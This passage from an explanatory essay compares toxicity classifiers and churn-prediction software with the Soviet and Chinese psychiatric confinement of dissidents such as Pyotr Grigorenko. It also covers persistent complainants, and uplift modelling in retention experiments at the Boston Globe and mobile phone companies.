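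The measure treats all losses alike. One of the tweets above the threshold celebrates the Holocaust, and few people would call its removal a loss to political debate. The simulation also assumes that nobody reacts to the removals. Some angry users would rephrase their posts, and people who had stayed away because of the abuse might join in. The study therefore measures the immediate loss of material, but not whether more or fewer people would end up speaking.

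Habibi and colleagues propose using a language model to rewrite toxic posts while keeping their content, instead of removing them. They found that this lowered toxicity and distorted the discussion less than removal. One of their examples, which Perspective scored at 0.99, is an obscene tweet that calls Mexico's government pigs who are ruining a beautiful country. In the rewritten version, the author "really" dislikes the government, which is "making poor choices".

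The rewritten post keeps the criticism but makes it much milder, and how angry people are is part of what a government needs to know. The rewriting would also attribute words to the author that she didn't choose. She can decide whether the new version still says what she means if the platform offers it as a suggestion, but not if the platform replaces her post under her name without asking.

### Why filtering can protect voice

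Leaving abuse online also silences people. Suppose a tenant complains publicly about the heating in her building, receives two hundred insults and never posts again. She will not appear in any count of censored posts, because no moderator deleted anything, but the other residents have still lost her complaint. An official's supporters can drive out critics this way without the official doing anything. An unfiltered forum therefore favours people who can best tolerate abuse or who have the most supporters willing to abuse others. Habibi and colleagues cite earlier research in which toxic language discouraged people from taking part and disproportionately silenced minorities.

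Human moderators cannot read hundreds of millions of comments a day, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect filter is often very little moderation. Filters can also hide comments without deleting them. Perspective's suggested uses include letting readers hide toxic comments for themselves, which would spare the tenant the insults while leaving them visible to others.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags too much LGBTQ+ content and African American English but misses much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups. These groups can therefore have their own posts removed while still being exposed to abuse.

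Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from people's social media feeds. Those people then spent less time on the platforms, viewed less content and saw fewer advertisements. Toxic posts apparently hold the attention of many readers, but they can still drive away the people they target. These measures of platform use do not show whether the targets speak more once the abuse is gone, so the result does not refute the case for filtering. It does suggest that a platform funded by advertising has a financial reason to filter less than those targets would want.

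### One complaint in three wordings

Suppose a council's housing director has ignored three reports of broken heating, and a tenant posts about it in one of these ways.

| Post | What a classifier may react to | What should matter | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The director ignored three reports about our heating. She should resign." | Little, though "resign" may be common in hostile comments | It criticises an official's conduct and makes a claim the council can check | Leave it up and answer it |
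| "The director is a useless bloody liar who let our kids freeze. She should resign." | Swearing and a personal insult | It makes much the same criticism and threatens nobody | Leave it up, perhaps after suggesting a calmer wording |
| "The director ignored three reports about our heating. I know where she parks, and I'll be waiting on Friday." | Possibly little, since it contains no swearing or insult | It implies harm at a particular place and time | Remove it, have a person assess the danger, and repair the heating |

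A classifier that relies on rude words would rank the angry post worse than the threat. The tweet about Mexico's government scored 0.99 even though it threatened no one. Perspective's separate threat score might distinguish the two posts, but Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using the service tend to keep only the overall toxicity score. A current language model would probably recognise the threat if instructed to look for threats.

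The right decision also depends on facts outside the post. The angry version would be harder to defend if the tenant had aimed it at a neighbour, or if it were one of five hundred messages to the director's private account. Perspective scores each text in isolation, so it gives the same score in all cases.

### Mistaken classifiers and restrictive policies

A site might remove an angry post because its policy bans abuse and the classifier mislabels anger as abuse. Better training data, a higher threshold or a human reviewer could help. But if the policy defines criticism of officials as abuse, a more accurate classifier makes things worse, because it also flags polite complaints.

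Newer moderation models make it easier to write such a policy. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma apply rules that the user writes in a prompt, so, as Hartmann and colleagues note, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition. Discourse, which makes forum software, planned to let administrators write their own instructions because it found that toxicity models flagged too many posts in its more lenient communities. But an administrator could also tell the model to flag anything that "undermines confidence in management".

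Outsiders can often tell whether a filter blocks criticism because of its tone or because of a policy by testing posts that differ in tone and in attitude. If the filter blocks "the director is bloody brilliant" and accepts a polite call for her resignation, it is reacting to tone. If it accepts the swearing and blocks the polite criticism, the policy is the more likely cause.

A ban on rudeness that applies equally to praise and criticism is harder to judge, because people who have gone three weeks without heating are more likely to break it than people who are content. Perspective's definition leaves even more room for dispute because it includes "unreasonable" comments, and the tenant and the director would probably disagree about whether asking her to resign is unreasonable.

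## When dissent was diagnosed as mental illness

Soviet psychiatrists treated certain requests to the state as symptoms of mental illness. When a court accepted such a diagnosis, officials could lock up a critic without answering the criticism. Chinese police and psychiatrists also confined dissidents as mentally ill, though scholars dispute how closely they followed the Soviet pattern.

### From objection to symptom

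Soviet leaders had practical and ideological reasons to put dissenters in psychiatric hospitals rather than prisons. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016) explains that a hospital could hold dissenters for as long as they kept their opinions, whereas a prison sentence would end. A diagnosis also meant that the state didn't have to answer those opinions and could keep claiming that everyone supported it. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said of people who might call for opposition to communism that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal."

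The authorities also had a diagnosis broad enough to apply to dissidents. From 1950 the Soviet Union permitted only the view of psychiatry held by Andrei Snezhnevsky's school in Moscow. In the 1960s and 1970s Western psychiatrists were narrowing the diagnosis of schizophrenia to its most severe forms. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, Snezhnevsky's school extended it to people who were not psychotic. Its diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia" described a disease that progressed slowly, without florid psychotic symptoms, and usually showed itself only in indirect signs and small changes of personality.

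The diagnosis of "mild" schizophrenia existed before it was used against dissidents. *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies* recounts that Moscow researchers had studied it since 1924. Because a patient could have the disease and seem healthy, doctors had great freedom in deciding what counted as a sign of it, and in political cases they included the patient's politics. The mathematician Leonid Plyushch joined a human rights group and wrote an open letter against a political trial. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry*, doctors diagnosed him with "sluggish schizophrenia" and "reformist delusions" after he had spent a year in prison. He was held in a special psychiatric hospital until 1976.

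In a criminal case, the process began when an investigator declared that he doubted the accused's sanity and ordered an examination. For well-known dissidents, this could mean several weeks at the Serbsky Institute of Forensic Psychiatry in Moscow. A panel of psychiatrists then advised the court on whether the accused was responsible for his actions. If the court found him not responsible, it could send him for compulsory treatment in a special psychiatric hospital under the Interior Ministry, with no fixed date of release. *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems* (2013) points out that the length of these stays caused little argument, because discharge looked like a medical decision rather than a political one.

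Local officials could have a critic committed to a psychiatric hospital without going to court. Peter Reddaway (1989), in *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, described the case of Yu. I. Sobolev, the former director of a timber yard, who had expressed unwelcome ideas at an election meeting that year. The district's party secretary telephoned a deputy police chief and said that Sobolev must be "taken out of circulation". The policeman telephoned a psychiatrist, who ordered Sobolev's admission without having seen him. The hospital found him normal. "What's one to do, if one's given an order?" the psychiatrist asked a reporter from the government newspaper Izvestiya.

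### Two panels examine the same man

Pyotr Grigorenko, a decorated major-general who taught at a military academy in Moscow, criticised the leadership at a party conference in 1961. His superiors dismissed him and later sent him to the Far East, where he began producing leaflets calling for a return to Lenin's principles. The authorities arrested him in February 1964. Psychiatrists at the Serbsky Institute diagnosed a "paranoid" development of the personality, citing his "reformist ideas", particularly about reorganising the state apparatus. He spent about a year in a special hospital in Leningrad and lost his rank and pension while he was there. Grigorenko objected that the state could not legally demote a madman, and that if he was sane it should put him on trial.

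After his release he loaded goods for shops. He also wrote open letters to the government, protested at political trials and supported the Crimean Tatars, who were trying to return to their homeland. In May 1969 the police arrested him in Tashkent and charged him with slandering the Soviet system. Two panels of psychiatrists then examined him within three months. The U.S. Senate published translations of both reports in the record of a 1972 hearing.

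| | Tashkent panel, August 1969 | Serbsky panel, November 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | One outpatient session, plus his records | About four weeks in the institute |
| His political activity | Purposeful, about real events, and based on convictions that others shared | The product of "paranoid reformist ideas" |
| His manner | Clear, coherent and courteous | Outwardly normal, which is typical of the illness |
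| His state in 1964 | Possibly a brief illness brought on by stress, now over | An illness from which he never fully recovered |
| Conclusion | Sane, with no need for a hospital examination | Not responsible for his actions, and in need of compulsory treatment |

Four psychiatrists in Tashkent had found nothing wrong with Grigorenko, and the Serbsky panel had to explain why. It said that an outpatient examination could not have revealed his illness because he behaved well, spoke coherently and had kept his knowledge and manners. It called all of these "characteristic of a pathological development of the personality". By that reasoning, no behaviour could have shown that he was sane.

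Psychiatrists can honestly disagree, and a month in hospital can reveal things a single interview misses. The Serbsky panel also reported disturbances in Grigorenko's brain waves and early hardening of his brain's arteries. He was 62 and had high blood pressure. But the panel never explained how any of this could have produced his opinions about Soviet law, and it based its recommendation on the "obstinate character" of his reformist ideas.

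Grigorenko's account, which he smuggled out of prison, is partisan but fits the official documents well. On the way to the institute, his guards told him to climb into a cold metal cage in which he could barely sit. He refused at first, but got in when he realised that doctors could use a scene at the airport as evidence against him. The panel's chairman asked why he had gone back to his "old ways" after treatment. Grigorenko replied that in 1964 he had called for a revolution, whereas now he was openly asking the state to obey its own laws. He added that if a normal Soviet citizen was one who bowed to every arbitrary official, then he was not normal.

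In February 1970 a court in Tashkent, in Grigorenko's absence, accepted the Serbsky panel's opinion and ordered compulsory treatment. The authorities had sought another opinion after an earlier panel found him sane, and stopped looking once the Serbsky panel found him ill. In 1971 Semyon Gluzman, a young Ukrainian psychiatrist, wrote a report concluding that the state had hospitalised Grigorenko for political reasons and without medical justification. *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry* recounts that Gluzman was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp and three in internal exile. In July 1972 another commission found no "improvement" in Grigorenko's health and kept him in hospital.

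### How many people

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who went through this system. Van Voren's *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) refers to thousands of hospitalised dissenters, and a common estimate is at least 20,000. Reddaway and the psychiatrist Sidney Bloch were more cautious, including a register of victims in their book *Russia's Political Hospitals* (1977). The register gives a minimum, because it can include only people whose cases became known. Sobolev spent a year and a half in hospital over three admissions, and nobody in the West had heard of him until Izvestiya printed his story.

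Counting every political defendant whom a court declared insane would overstate the abuse, since some of them really were ill. Official statistics are little help because they conflict. In 1988 the health ministry's chief psychiatrist claimed that 5.6 million citizens were on the psychiatric register, while the state statistics committee put the figure for the same date at 10.4 million.

### The world's psychiatrists respond

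In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent Western psychiatrists the official reports on Grigorenko and five other people. He asked only whether the reports contained enough evidence to justify isolating the six from society. More than 40 psychiatrists replied in a letter to The Times that September, when Bukovsky was already under arrest. They thought four of the six showed no symptoms that called for treatment, and they urged their colleagues to raise the matter at that year's congress of the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), an international body of national psychiatric societies.

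The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) took six years to condemn the Soviet Union for its abuse of psychiatry. It did so in 1977, the same year it adopted the Declaration of Hawaii, which bars psychiatrists from taking part in the compulsory treatment of people who are not ill. According to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*, the Soviet psychiatric society resigned from the WPA in 1983 rather than face almost certain expulsion. The New York Review of Books reported that even in 1988, the WPA's leaders refused to allow discussion of Soviet abuse at a regional meeting. The Soviet society returned in 1989, subject to conditions.

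Earlier that year the Soviet government had let an official American delegation interview patients of its own choosing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*, the Americans asked to see 37 people in hospital, and 17 of them were free by the time the delegation arrived three months later. The delegation interviewed 27 patients and former patients, 24 of whom had a Soviet diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. In many political cases, the recorded symptoms included "delusions of reformism" or "anti-Soviet thoughts".

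Reddaway, who travelled with the delegation, testified that it examined five hospitalised dissidents whom it saw no reason to confine. Several patients told the visitors that they had been warned not to criticise the hospitals. When two young psychiatrists came to the delegation's hotel in Kazan to explain what it had not seen, the deputy director of the local special hospital threw them out. The release of 17 patients when the delegation asked to meet them also suggests that they were not seriously ill, since so many were unlikely to have recovered at the same time.

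In *Psychiatrists on the Side of the Angels*, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone (2002) disputes the accepted history. He grants that there were isolated political cases but argues that Western critics exaggerated their extent, partly out of concern for Soviet Jews who wanted to emigrate. He notes that most psychiatrists now share Snezhnevsky's view of schizophrenia as a biological disorder with a genetic cause, and he believes that Soviet psychiatrists usually diagnosed dissidents in good faith. Stone had examined General Grigorenko, who told him that if American psychiatrists also took a readiness to risk one's life as evidence of illness, "I'm probably a madman."

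Stone is more convincing about the psychiatrists' good faith than about the science. Van Voren, a committed opponent of the Soviet system, agrees that most Soviet psychiatrists sincerely thought dissidents were ill, though he considers their leaders cynical. But sincere doctors can still confine healthy people, and even if Snezhnevsky was right about what causes schizophrenia, wanting to reform the government is not evidence of having it.

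### Political cases in China

Robin Munro's *Political Psychiatry in Post-Mao China and its Origins in the Cultural Revolution* (2002) draws mainly on textbooks and journals by Chinese psychiatrists. A 1994 textbook describes "political mania", in which patients study politics intensively, form their own theories and try to spread them. Its example is a man who left his job to research "modern humanism". When Chinese journals rejected his long manuscripts, he asked foreigners to publish them. Some psychiatrists took it as a sign of illness that a protester signed his real name and did not run away, because they thought this showed no "instinct for self-preservation".

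If the psychiatrists declared such a person insane, the police usually sent him to a closed ward for an indefinite period, often in an Ankang hospital, a police-run institution for mentally ill offenders. China had 20 of these hospitals when Munro wrote. At the one in Hangzhou, political cases made up 7.8% of admissions from 1978 to 1989. The share was highest in 1978 (17.1%) and 1989 (14.6%), both years when China had a democracy movement. The simpler explanation for these peaks is that the police arrested more protesters, though it is possible that more mentally ill people took part in politics then.

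The forensic psychiatrist Jia Yicheng combined 12 Chinese studies of criminal defendants who had undergone psychiatric assessment in a larger survey. Political speech or action accounted for 27.5% of the cases from the 1950s to 1976, but about 3% of those from 1981 to 1986. Other studies from the 1980s found higher shares, typically 10 to 15%. These percentages measure how often the police sent political suspects to psychiatrists, not how many of those suspects were healthy.

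Munro allows that some, perhaps many, of these people were mentally ill, but argues that most of them should never have faced arrest or a forensic assessment, because they had only expressed an opinion.

Munro's critics attacked his evidence. Lee and Kleinman (2002), in *Psychiatry in its political and professional contexts*, charged that Munro relied "entirely on indirect accounts and unconfirmed sources that are clearly biased". That is unfair as a description of the textbooks and statistics, which came from Chinese psychiatrists who had no obvious reason to invent political cases. Stone objected that Munro treated journal articles as official statements and combined samples that were not comparable. He also thought many of the quoted passages showed psychiatrists struggling with a real problem, since American patients have delusions about the CIA and Chinese patients can have them about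 their own government.

Stone's best objection concerns Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China began to suppress in 1999. In the cases Munro cited, the police generally forced believers into ordinary hospitals without any forensic examination, so these cases do not show a Soviet-style system of false diagnoses by experts. In one of them, a doctor admitted to a woman's family that she had no mental illness, but said the hospital had to medicate her because the police had sent her. Stone reads this as evidence that psychiatrists were coerced too. It also shows that a state can use a hospital as a prison without a convincing diagnosis. Jia himself acknowledged in 1998 that practices similar to the Soviet ones had occurred in parts of China.

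Chinese authorities have also used hospitals against people with no political programme. Petitioners travel to Beijing to complain about officials in their home provinces. Van Voren reports that many end up in hospital, where staff frighten them with psychiatric "treatment" and nobody hears their complaints. The label "litigious mania" in the 1994 textbook, for a condition in which delusions of persecution predominate, could also fit them.

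### Russia after the Soviet Union

Political hospitalisation almost ceased when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but new cases appeared in the following decades. A court ordered Mikhail Kosenko into psychiatric treatment after he took part in a 2012 protest in Moscow's Bolotnaya Square. He left hospital after six months, which van Voren attributes to international attention. In 2016 van Voren did not consider such cases part of a systematic campaign. Most victims had quarrelled with regional officials, or with private enemies who could bribe a court.

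He also thought the old ideas survived partly because 80 to 90% of Russian psychiatrists knew no second language, which let their leaders present sluggish schizophrenia as an internationally accepted diagnosis. In April 2021 the WPA publicly congratulated Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers of that diagnosis, on his 90th birthday.

Democracies have had isolated cases too. Van Voren cites a social worker in the Netherlands whom the defence ministry tried to silence by falsifying several of his psychiatric diagnoses.

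### Complainants who will not stop

Some people pursue complaints in ways that ruin their own lives and frighten others. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists called this "querulous paranoia". The diagnosis later fell into disrepute because critics said it turned the determination to claim one's rights into an illness. Mullen and Lester (2006), in *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners*, note that it disappeared from psychiatry just as organisations for handling complaints were multiplying.

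For *Unusually persistent complainants* (2004), Lester, Wilson and colleagues asked staff at six Australian ombudsman's offices to fill in questionnaires about 52 exceptionally persistent complainants and 44 other people with similar complaints.

| | Persistent complainants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the case | 35 months | 8.3 months |
| Case resolved by the time it closed | 23% | 87% |
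| Threatened staff by telephone or in person | 52% | 0% |
| Damaged close relationships by pursuing the complaint | 31% | 2% |
| Had suffered no substantial loss, in the staff's opinion | 31% | 9% |
| Complaint handled properly at first, in the staff's opinion | 53% | 46% |

The threats were serious. One complainant wrote "I know where you live", and 16% of the persistent group threatened suicide. Staff who receive such letters need protection, and some of the writers need help.

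Yet the staff reported that nearly half of the persistent complainants had been treated poorly when they first complained, and that about two-thirds had suffered a substantial loss. Lester and colleagues had hoped to show that bad handling created persistent complainants. They found no difference in handling between the groups, but they had only the staff's impressions and never interviewed the complainants. Pal (2004), in *In defence of complainants*, objected that nobody had independently examined the complaints, so readers could not tell whether they had merit. If an office wrongly rejects complaints, the people who come back will be those who are not easily discouraged.

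The persistent group also wrote much longer letters, and 57% of the group used at least three forms of emphasis, such as capitals and repeated underlining, compared with 11% of the others. Lester and colleagues suggested that such habits could serve as an early warning. But if one complainant in 100 becomes unusually persistent, these figures imply that only about 5% of the people who write this way would become persistent. Lester and colleagues also warned that identifying people early would be "worse than useless" without an effective way to help them, because it would only stigmatise them.

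Ms. C., the AT&T customer with the recurring billing error, was right about her bill, yet she would have matched part of the profile. Long calls, numerous calls and appeals to other agencies were all far more common among persistent complainants.

### What made the abuse possible

Soviet psychiatrists could diagnose Grigorenko because the category was so loosely defined. Ordinary psychiatry also has vague boundaries, and Stone is right that no clear line separates eccentric beliefs from delusional ones. But an X-ray can show that a suspected broken leg is intact, whereas the Serbsky panel did not say what evidence would have shown that Grigorenko had no paranoid development of the personality.

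The doctors who assessed Grigorenko also depended on the authorities he was criticising. He asked for three doctors of his own choice to join the Tashkent panel, and the authorities refused. The panel still found him sane, and Reddaway notes that many psychiatrists quietly avoided taking part in abuse. But the state could take the case to a more obliging panel, and after Gluzman was sentenced, other doctors knew they might be punished for giving an independent opinion.

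During his first confinement, his doctors noted that he did not admit to being ill, and this counted against him. He was released after the hospital reported a more "critical attitude" to what he had done, but in 1969 the Serbsky chairman quoted his admission of past mistakes as a reason to doubt his sanity. His doctors could treat either defending his actions or regretting them as a sign of illness. People with psychosis do often deny that they are ill, so a denial can't prove that someone is healthy, but it shouldn't count as a symptom without independent evidence of illness.

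Finally, he had no effective appeal. By his account, he sent 15 statements and complaints to two prosecutors and never received a proper answer. The finding of insanity then kept him out of his trial, where he could have challenged it. Ms. C., by contrast, could turn to a consumer group independent of AT&T.

### How far the comparison with software holds

The closest resemblance is that attention shifts from the complaint to the person making it. Grigorenko wrote about trials and the treatment of the Crimean Tatars, and officials could have checked whether he was right. The Serbsky panel considered how firmly he held his views, not whether they were true. A company does the same on a far smaller scale when it labels Ms. C. an angry customer when it should record a billing error. A chatbot that judges a user to be distressed can also draw attention away from what she said, and so can a police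 report that refers to "paranoid views regarding AI".

A loosely defined category is easy to build into software. A rule against anything that "undermines confidence in management" is almost as broad as reformism, and the managers it protects may also choose and pay for the software. A classifier also lacks the independence the Tashkent psychiatrists showed, so any refusal has to come from the people who build or operate it. But outsiders can test a classifier with altered posts, which nobody could do with the Serbsky panel.

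Most scoring systems do not count denial as confirmation. For instance, an author's later objections do not change the score that Perspective API gives a comment. But a company could accidentally make denial count as confirmation if it combined a customer's messages into one running hostility score, because an angry message disputing the score would raise it. The company could avoid this by excluding objections from the calculation and sending them to someone who can correct the score.

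The comparison mostly fails on consequences. When Grigorenko went on hunger strike in Tashkent, guards put him in a straitjacket, beat him and force-fed him. His wife said that during his first confinement he shared a cell with a man who had killed his own six-year-old daughter. Other dissidents received excruciating injections of the drug sulphazine. Bonnie (2002), in *Political Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union and in China*, calls the psychiatric confinement of healthy people especially pernicious because it turns medicine into punishment and adds fraud to the violation of their rights. A customer with a bad churn score may miss a discount or wait longer on the phone, but she keeps her liberty and legal rights and can usually take her business elsewhere.

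But software can affect far more people. The Serbsky Institute took four weeks and five specialists to evaluate one general, whereas a classifier can label a million people in an afternoon. For most commercial uses, this means many small harms rather than a few terrible ones, which is a different problem.

The comparison becomes much closer if a score reaches people who can detain someone. Only two telephone calls put Sobolev in hospital, and an automated alert could replace the first. If the police relied on the threat classifier described earlier and sent everyone whose post it flagged for a psychiatric assessment, nearly all of these people would have threatened nobody. Each would arrive under police escort and have to convince a doctor that they were not a threat.

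## Predicting who will leave and getting them to stay

Companies also compute churn scores for customers who have not complained, so they can try to keep them before they decide to leave. Employers compute similar scores for staff who may resign. In *Predicting Subscriber Dissatisfaction and Improving Retention in the Wireless Telecommunications Industry* (2000), Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues used machine learning to predict which mobile phone customers would switch to another company. Customers often leave because they are dissatisfied, as the title suggests, but they also leave for other reasons, and the software learns only from who left. A company also can't tell from a good prediction what would make the customer stay.

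### From customer records to a score

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) describe how they built a churn score for digital subscribers to the Boston Globe. They summarised what the newspaper knew about each subscriber on 30 January 2018 as 183 inputs, including payment history, past complaints and the number of articles recently read. The training label was 1 if the subscriber left in the following six months and 0 if she stayed. The software learned which combinations of inputs tended to come before a departure, then gave each subscriber a score between 0 and 1.

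In a test on 8,000 subscribers, the best program predicted that 64 would leave, and 60 of them did. It missed another 205 who left. Its accuracy was 97.4%, but predicting that everyone would stay would have been 96.7% accurate.

The most useful inputs concerned the subscriber's payment card. The newspaper told the researchers that expired cards caused more than a quarter of departures. None of the 20 most useful inputs counted complaints. A contented reader whose card was about to expire could therefore get a higher score than an angry one with a valid card.

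The company then has to decide how high a customer's risk of leaving must be before it acts. The Globe planned to take $1.94 a week off the price for eight weeks, which would waste $15.52 on anyone who would have stayed at full price. Yang and colleagues estimated that the newspaper would gain about $12.20 by persuading someone who was about to leave to stay an extra month. On those figures, the offer pays for itself only when the risk of leaving is above 56%, even assuming the discount always works.

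Companies still use risk scores without testing that assumption. *Interpretable Social Network Churn Prediction via Ergodic Markov Chains* (McQuistion, Sharan and Zaheer, 2026) describes a score that Microsoft has used since October 2025 to monitor its business customers' internal social networks. Of the networks in the highest risk tier, 54.3% collapsed or shrank below 100 monthly users within five months, compared with 0.3% in the lowest tier. Microsoft's product teams use the score to decide which customers to help first, but the paper reports no test of whether that help prevents decline.

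### Why the riskiest customers may be the wrong targets

A company that wants to reduce departures needs to know how much its action changes a customer's chance of staying. This is the uplift:

uplift(*x*) = P(stay | contacted, *x*) − P(stay | not contacted, *x*)

Here *x* stands for everything the company knows about the customer. In principle, each customer belongs to one of four groups, depending on what she would do in each case.

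| | Would stay if not contacted | Would leave if not contacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Would stay if contacted** | Stays anyway | Persuadable |
| **Would leave if contacted** | "Sleeping dog" | Leaves anyway |

The only customers worth contacting are the persuadable ones, who would stay if contacted but leave otherwise. The company wastes effort on customers who would stay or leave anyway, and contact drives away the "sleeping dogs", who would have stayed if left alone.

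Nobody can tell for certain which group a customer is in, because the company either contacts her or doesn't, and never sees what she would have done otherwise. It can only estimate the average effect on customers who resemble her. That average equals the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. An uplift of zero could mean that contact affects nobody, or that it saves one customer in ten and drives away another one in ten.

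Suppose a company has three kinds of customer, with 1,000 people of each kind, and is considering a special offer.

| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 (60%) | 580 (58%) | 20 kept |
| B | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 100 kept |
| C | 100 (10%) | 180 (18%) | 80 lost |

Suppose the company can afford 1,000 offers. If it sends them to the customers most likely to leave, they all go to the A customers, and the company keeps 20 people who would otherwise have left. Sending them to the B customers would keep 100. At $10 an offer, the company pays $500 for every A customer it keeps and $100 for every B customer. Sending the offer to all 3,000 people keeps only 40 more than doing nothing, because the losses among the C customers cancel most of the gains. A more accurate churn score would not help, since the risks in this example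 are already exactly right.

Yang and colleagues point out that risk does limit how much an offer can help. If a customer has a 10% chance of leaving, no offer can reduce it by more than 10 percentage points. High-risk customers are therefore a reasonable first guess at whom to target when a company has no experimental results. In the example, though, the offer could have saved up to 600 A customers and saved only 20.

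To estimate uplift, a company contacts a random sample of customers and leaves a similar sample alone. Software then looks for customer characteristics that go with a large difference in departure rates between the two groups. The company can check the predictions by ranking customers by predicted uplift and testing whether contact prevented more departures near the top of the list. It then contacts the customers with the highest predicted uplift, and nobody whose predicted uplift is negative.

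How a company measures success also affects whom it contacts. In *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes*, Shteingart, Parush and colleagues (2022) warn that if managers judge a retention team by how many of the contacted customers stay, the team will do best by contacting people who would have stayed anyway. In the example, 82% of the C customers stay after an offer, compared with 42% of the A customers. A team judged this way would rather contact the C customers, even though every thousand offers drive 80 of them away.

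### Campaigns that drove customers away

Sleeping dogs exist in practice. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, ran an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. The customers were spending far more than their plans' fixed monthly fee, and based on their recent usage, a larger plan would have saved them money. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend a larger plan and offer $15 of credit a month for three months if they switched. It did not call the other 10,058.

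Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had called left, compared with 6.4% of those it had not. The company therefore lost about 1,900 customers because of the calls.

The damage was among the 53,261 customers who turned the offer down, 10.1% of whom left. The company could easily have missed it by looking only at the 828 who accepted, because 5.9% of them left, slightly below the rate among customers who received no call. Those who accepted had chosen to do so and were probably less inclined to leave in the first place.

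Ascarza and colleagues give two explanations. The call may have reminded customers that changing plans was easy, and some may then have looked at other companies too. Consistent with this, 8.2% of customers who rejected the offer later changed plan within the company anyway, compared with 6.5% of those the company had not called. The call may also have drawn attention to how much customers were spending. It raised departures by 4.8 percentage points among people whose spending varied a lot from month to month, compared with 2.7 points among steadier users. The researchers could not see whether the people who left joined a competitor.

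In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested whether companies could better choose which customers to target. In one experiment, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In another, a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer led to churn rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than choosing them by their risk of leaving. In some cases, contacting the riskiest customers increased departures. As Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, these comparisons are simulations based on the experimental data, and the companies did not run the two targeting rules against each other.

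Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Segment Discovery*, found the same problem at an online business that predicted each customer's chance of continuing to pay for its services. Its policy was to send messages about further services to everyone who scored below 0.391, a threshold it had carefully chosen from past data. The researchers, who worked at Amazon, sent the message to a random group of customers and compared them with others at every level of the score. Above 0.6, the message made almost no difference. Customers with low scores, whom the policy was meant to keep, tended to be less likely to stay if they received it.

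Li and colleagues calculated that the company should message only 6.5% of its customers, chosen by uplift. They estimated that this would raise the retention rate, relative to the old policy, by 2.35% using one method and by only 0.65% using another. The case against the old policy is stronger than the case for its replacement because the researchers measured the harm in an experiment but only estimated the improvement.

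Contact often has little effect either way. *Qini-Based Uplift Regression* (Belbahri, Murua and colleagues, 2019) reports that a North American insurer made courtesy calls to home insurance customers whose policies were up for renewal. Of the customers it called, 96.5% renewed, compared with 96.9% of those it didn't call. With 20,997 policies in the experiment, a difference this small could easily be chance. Published studies may exaggerate how often contact drives customers away, because a campaign that backfires makes a more interesting paper than one that does nothing.

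### Leaving dissatisfied customers undisturbed

The company in the worked example should not send its offer to the C customers. If it wants to keep as many of them as possible, it should also avoid anything else that might make them think about their choice, such as a summary of what they have spent or a reminder that their contract is about to renew.

Many of these customers may already be unhappy. *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, a paper from a consultancy that specialises in uplift, argues that dissatisfied customers often stay mainly out of lethargy. A call from the company can turn their vague dissatisfaction into a decision to leave. The consultancy recommends contacting only the customers whom this is likely to persuade to stay.

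This advice is harmless when the contact is a nuisance. Customers lose nothing if an insurer skips a courtesy call, and one who leaves because a salesman interrupted her dinner was not necessarily unhappy before. The South American calls were different because they told people how to pay less. If the company stopped calling because of the experiment, it would keep about 1,900 more customers, but many of them would go on overpaying. That would be suppression even though the company did nothing, because fewer people would leave while the reason for leaving remained.

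The company could instead move customers to the cheapest suitable plan without asking them to choose. That would remove a reason to leave without the risk of a phone call, but the company would lose the extra money those customers had been paying. A program that optimises revenue could therefore recommend saying nothing to customers, even when they would prefer to be moved to the cheaper plan.

The same calculation explains why a company might oppose a rule requiring it to remind all customers before their contracts renew. If a reminder affected the C customers as the offer did, the company would lose 80 of them, who would prefer to leave once they thought about it.

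### Repairs, guidance and discounts

A company that decides to act can try to remove the customer's reason for leaving. For Ms. C., the AT&T customer, this would have meant permanently correcting her bill. A churn score alone would not have revealed the error, so the company would have had to examine the score's inputs or ask her.

Some customers leave because they cannot get a product to work. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* reports a 2011 experiment with 2,673 new customers of a cloud computing provider. The provider showed 366 of them how to use the basic features, which halved the number who left in the first week and reduced the number of questions they asked by 19.55%. They probably asked fewer questions because they needed less help. A company could also reduce questions by making it harder to ask them, but this provider had offered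 customers more help.

A discount is easier to automate because the company doesn't need to know why a customer wants to leave. In August 2018 the Boston Globe cut the price for 806 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues gave subscribers with a higher predicted risk of leaving a better chance of receiving the discount, but included some low-risk subscribers to compare the effects. The discount reduced departures, most clearly among the riskiest tenth of subscribers. The average effects were only marginally significant, so the evidence that it worked for subscribers in general is weak. The experiment does show that high-risk customers can sometimes be good targets for discounts.

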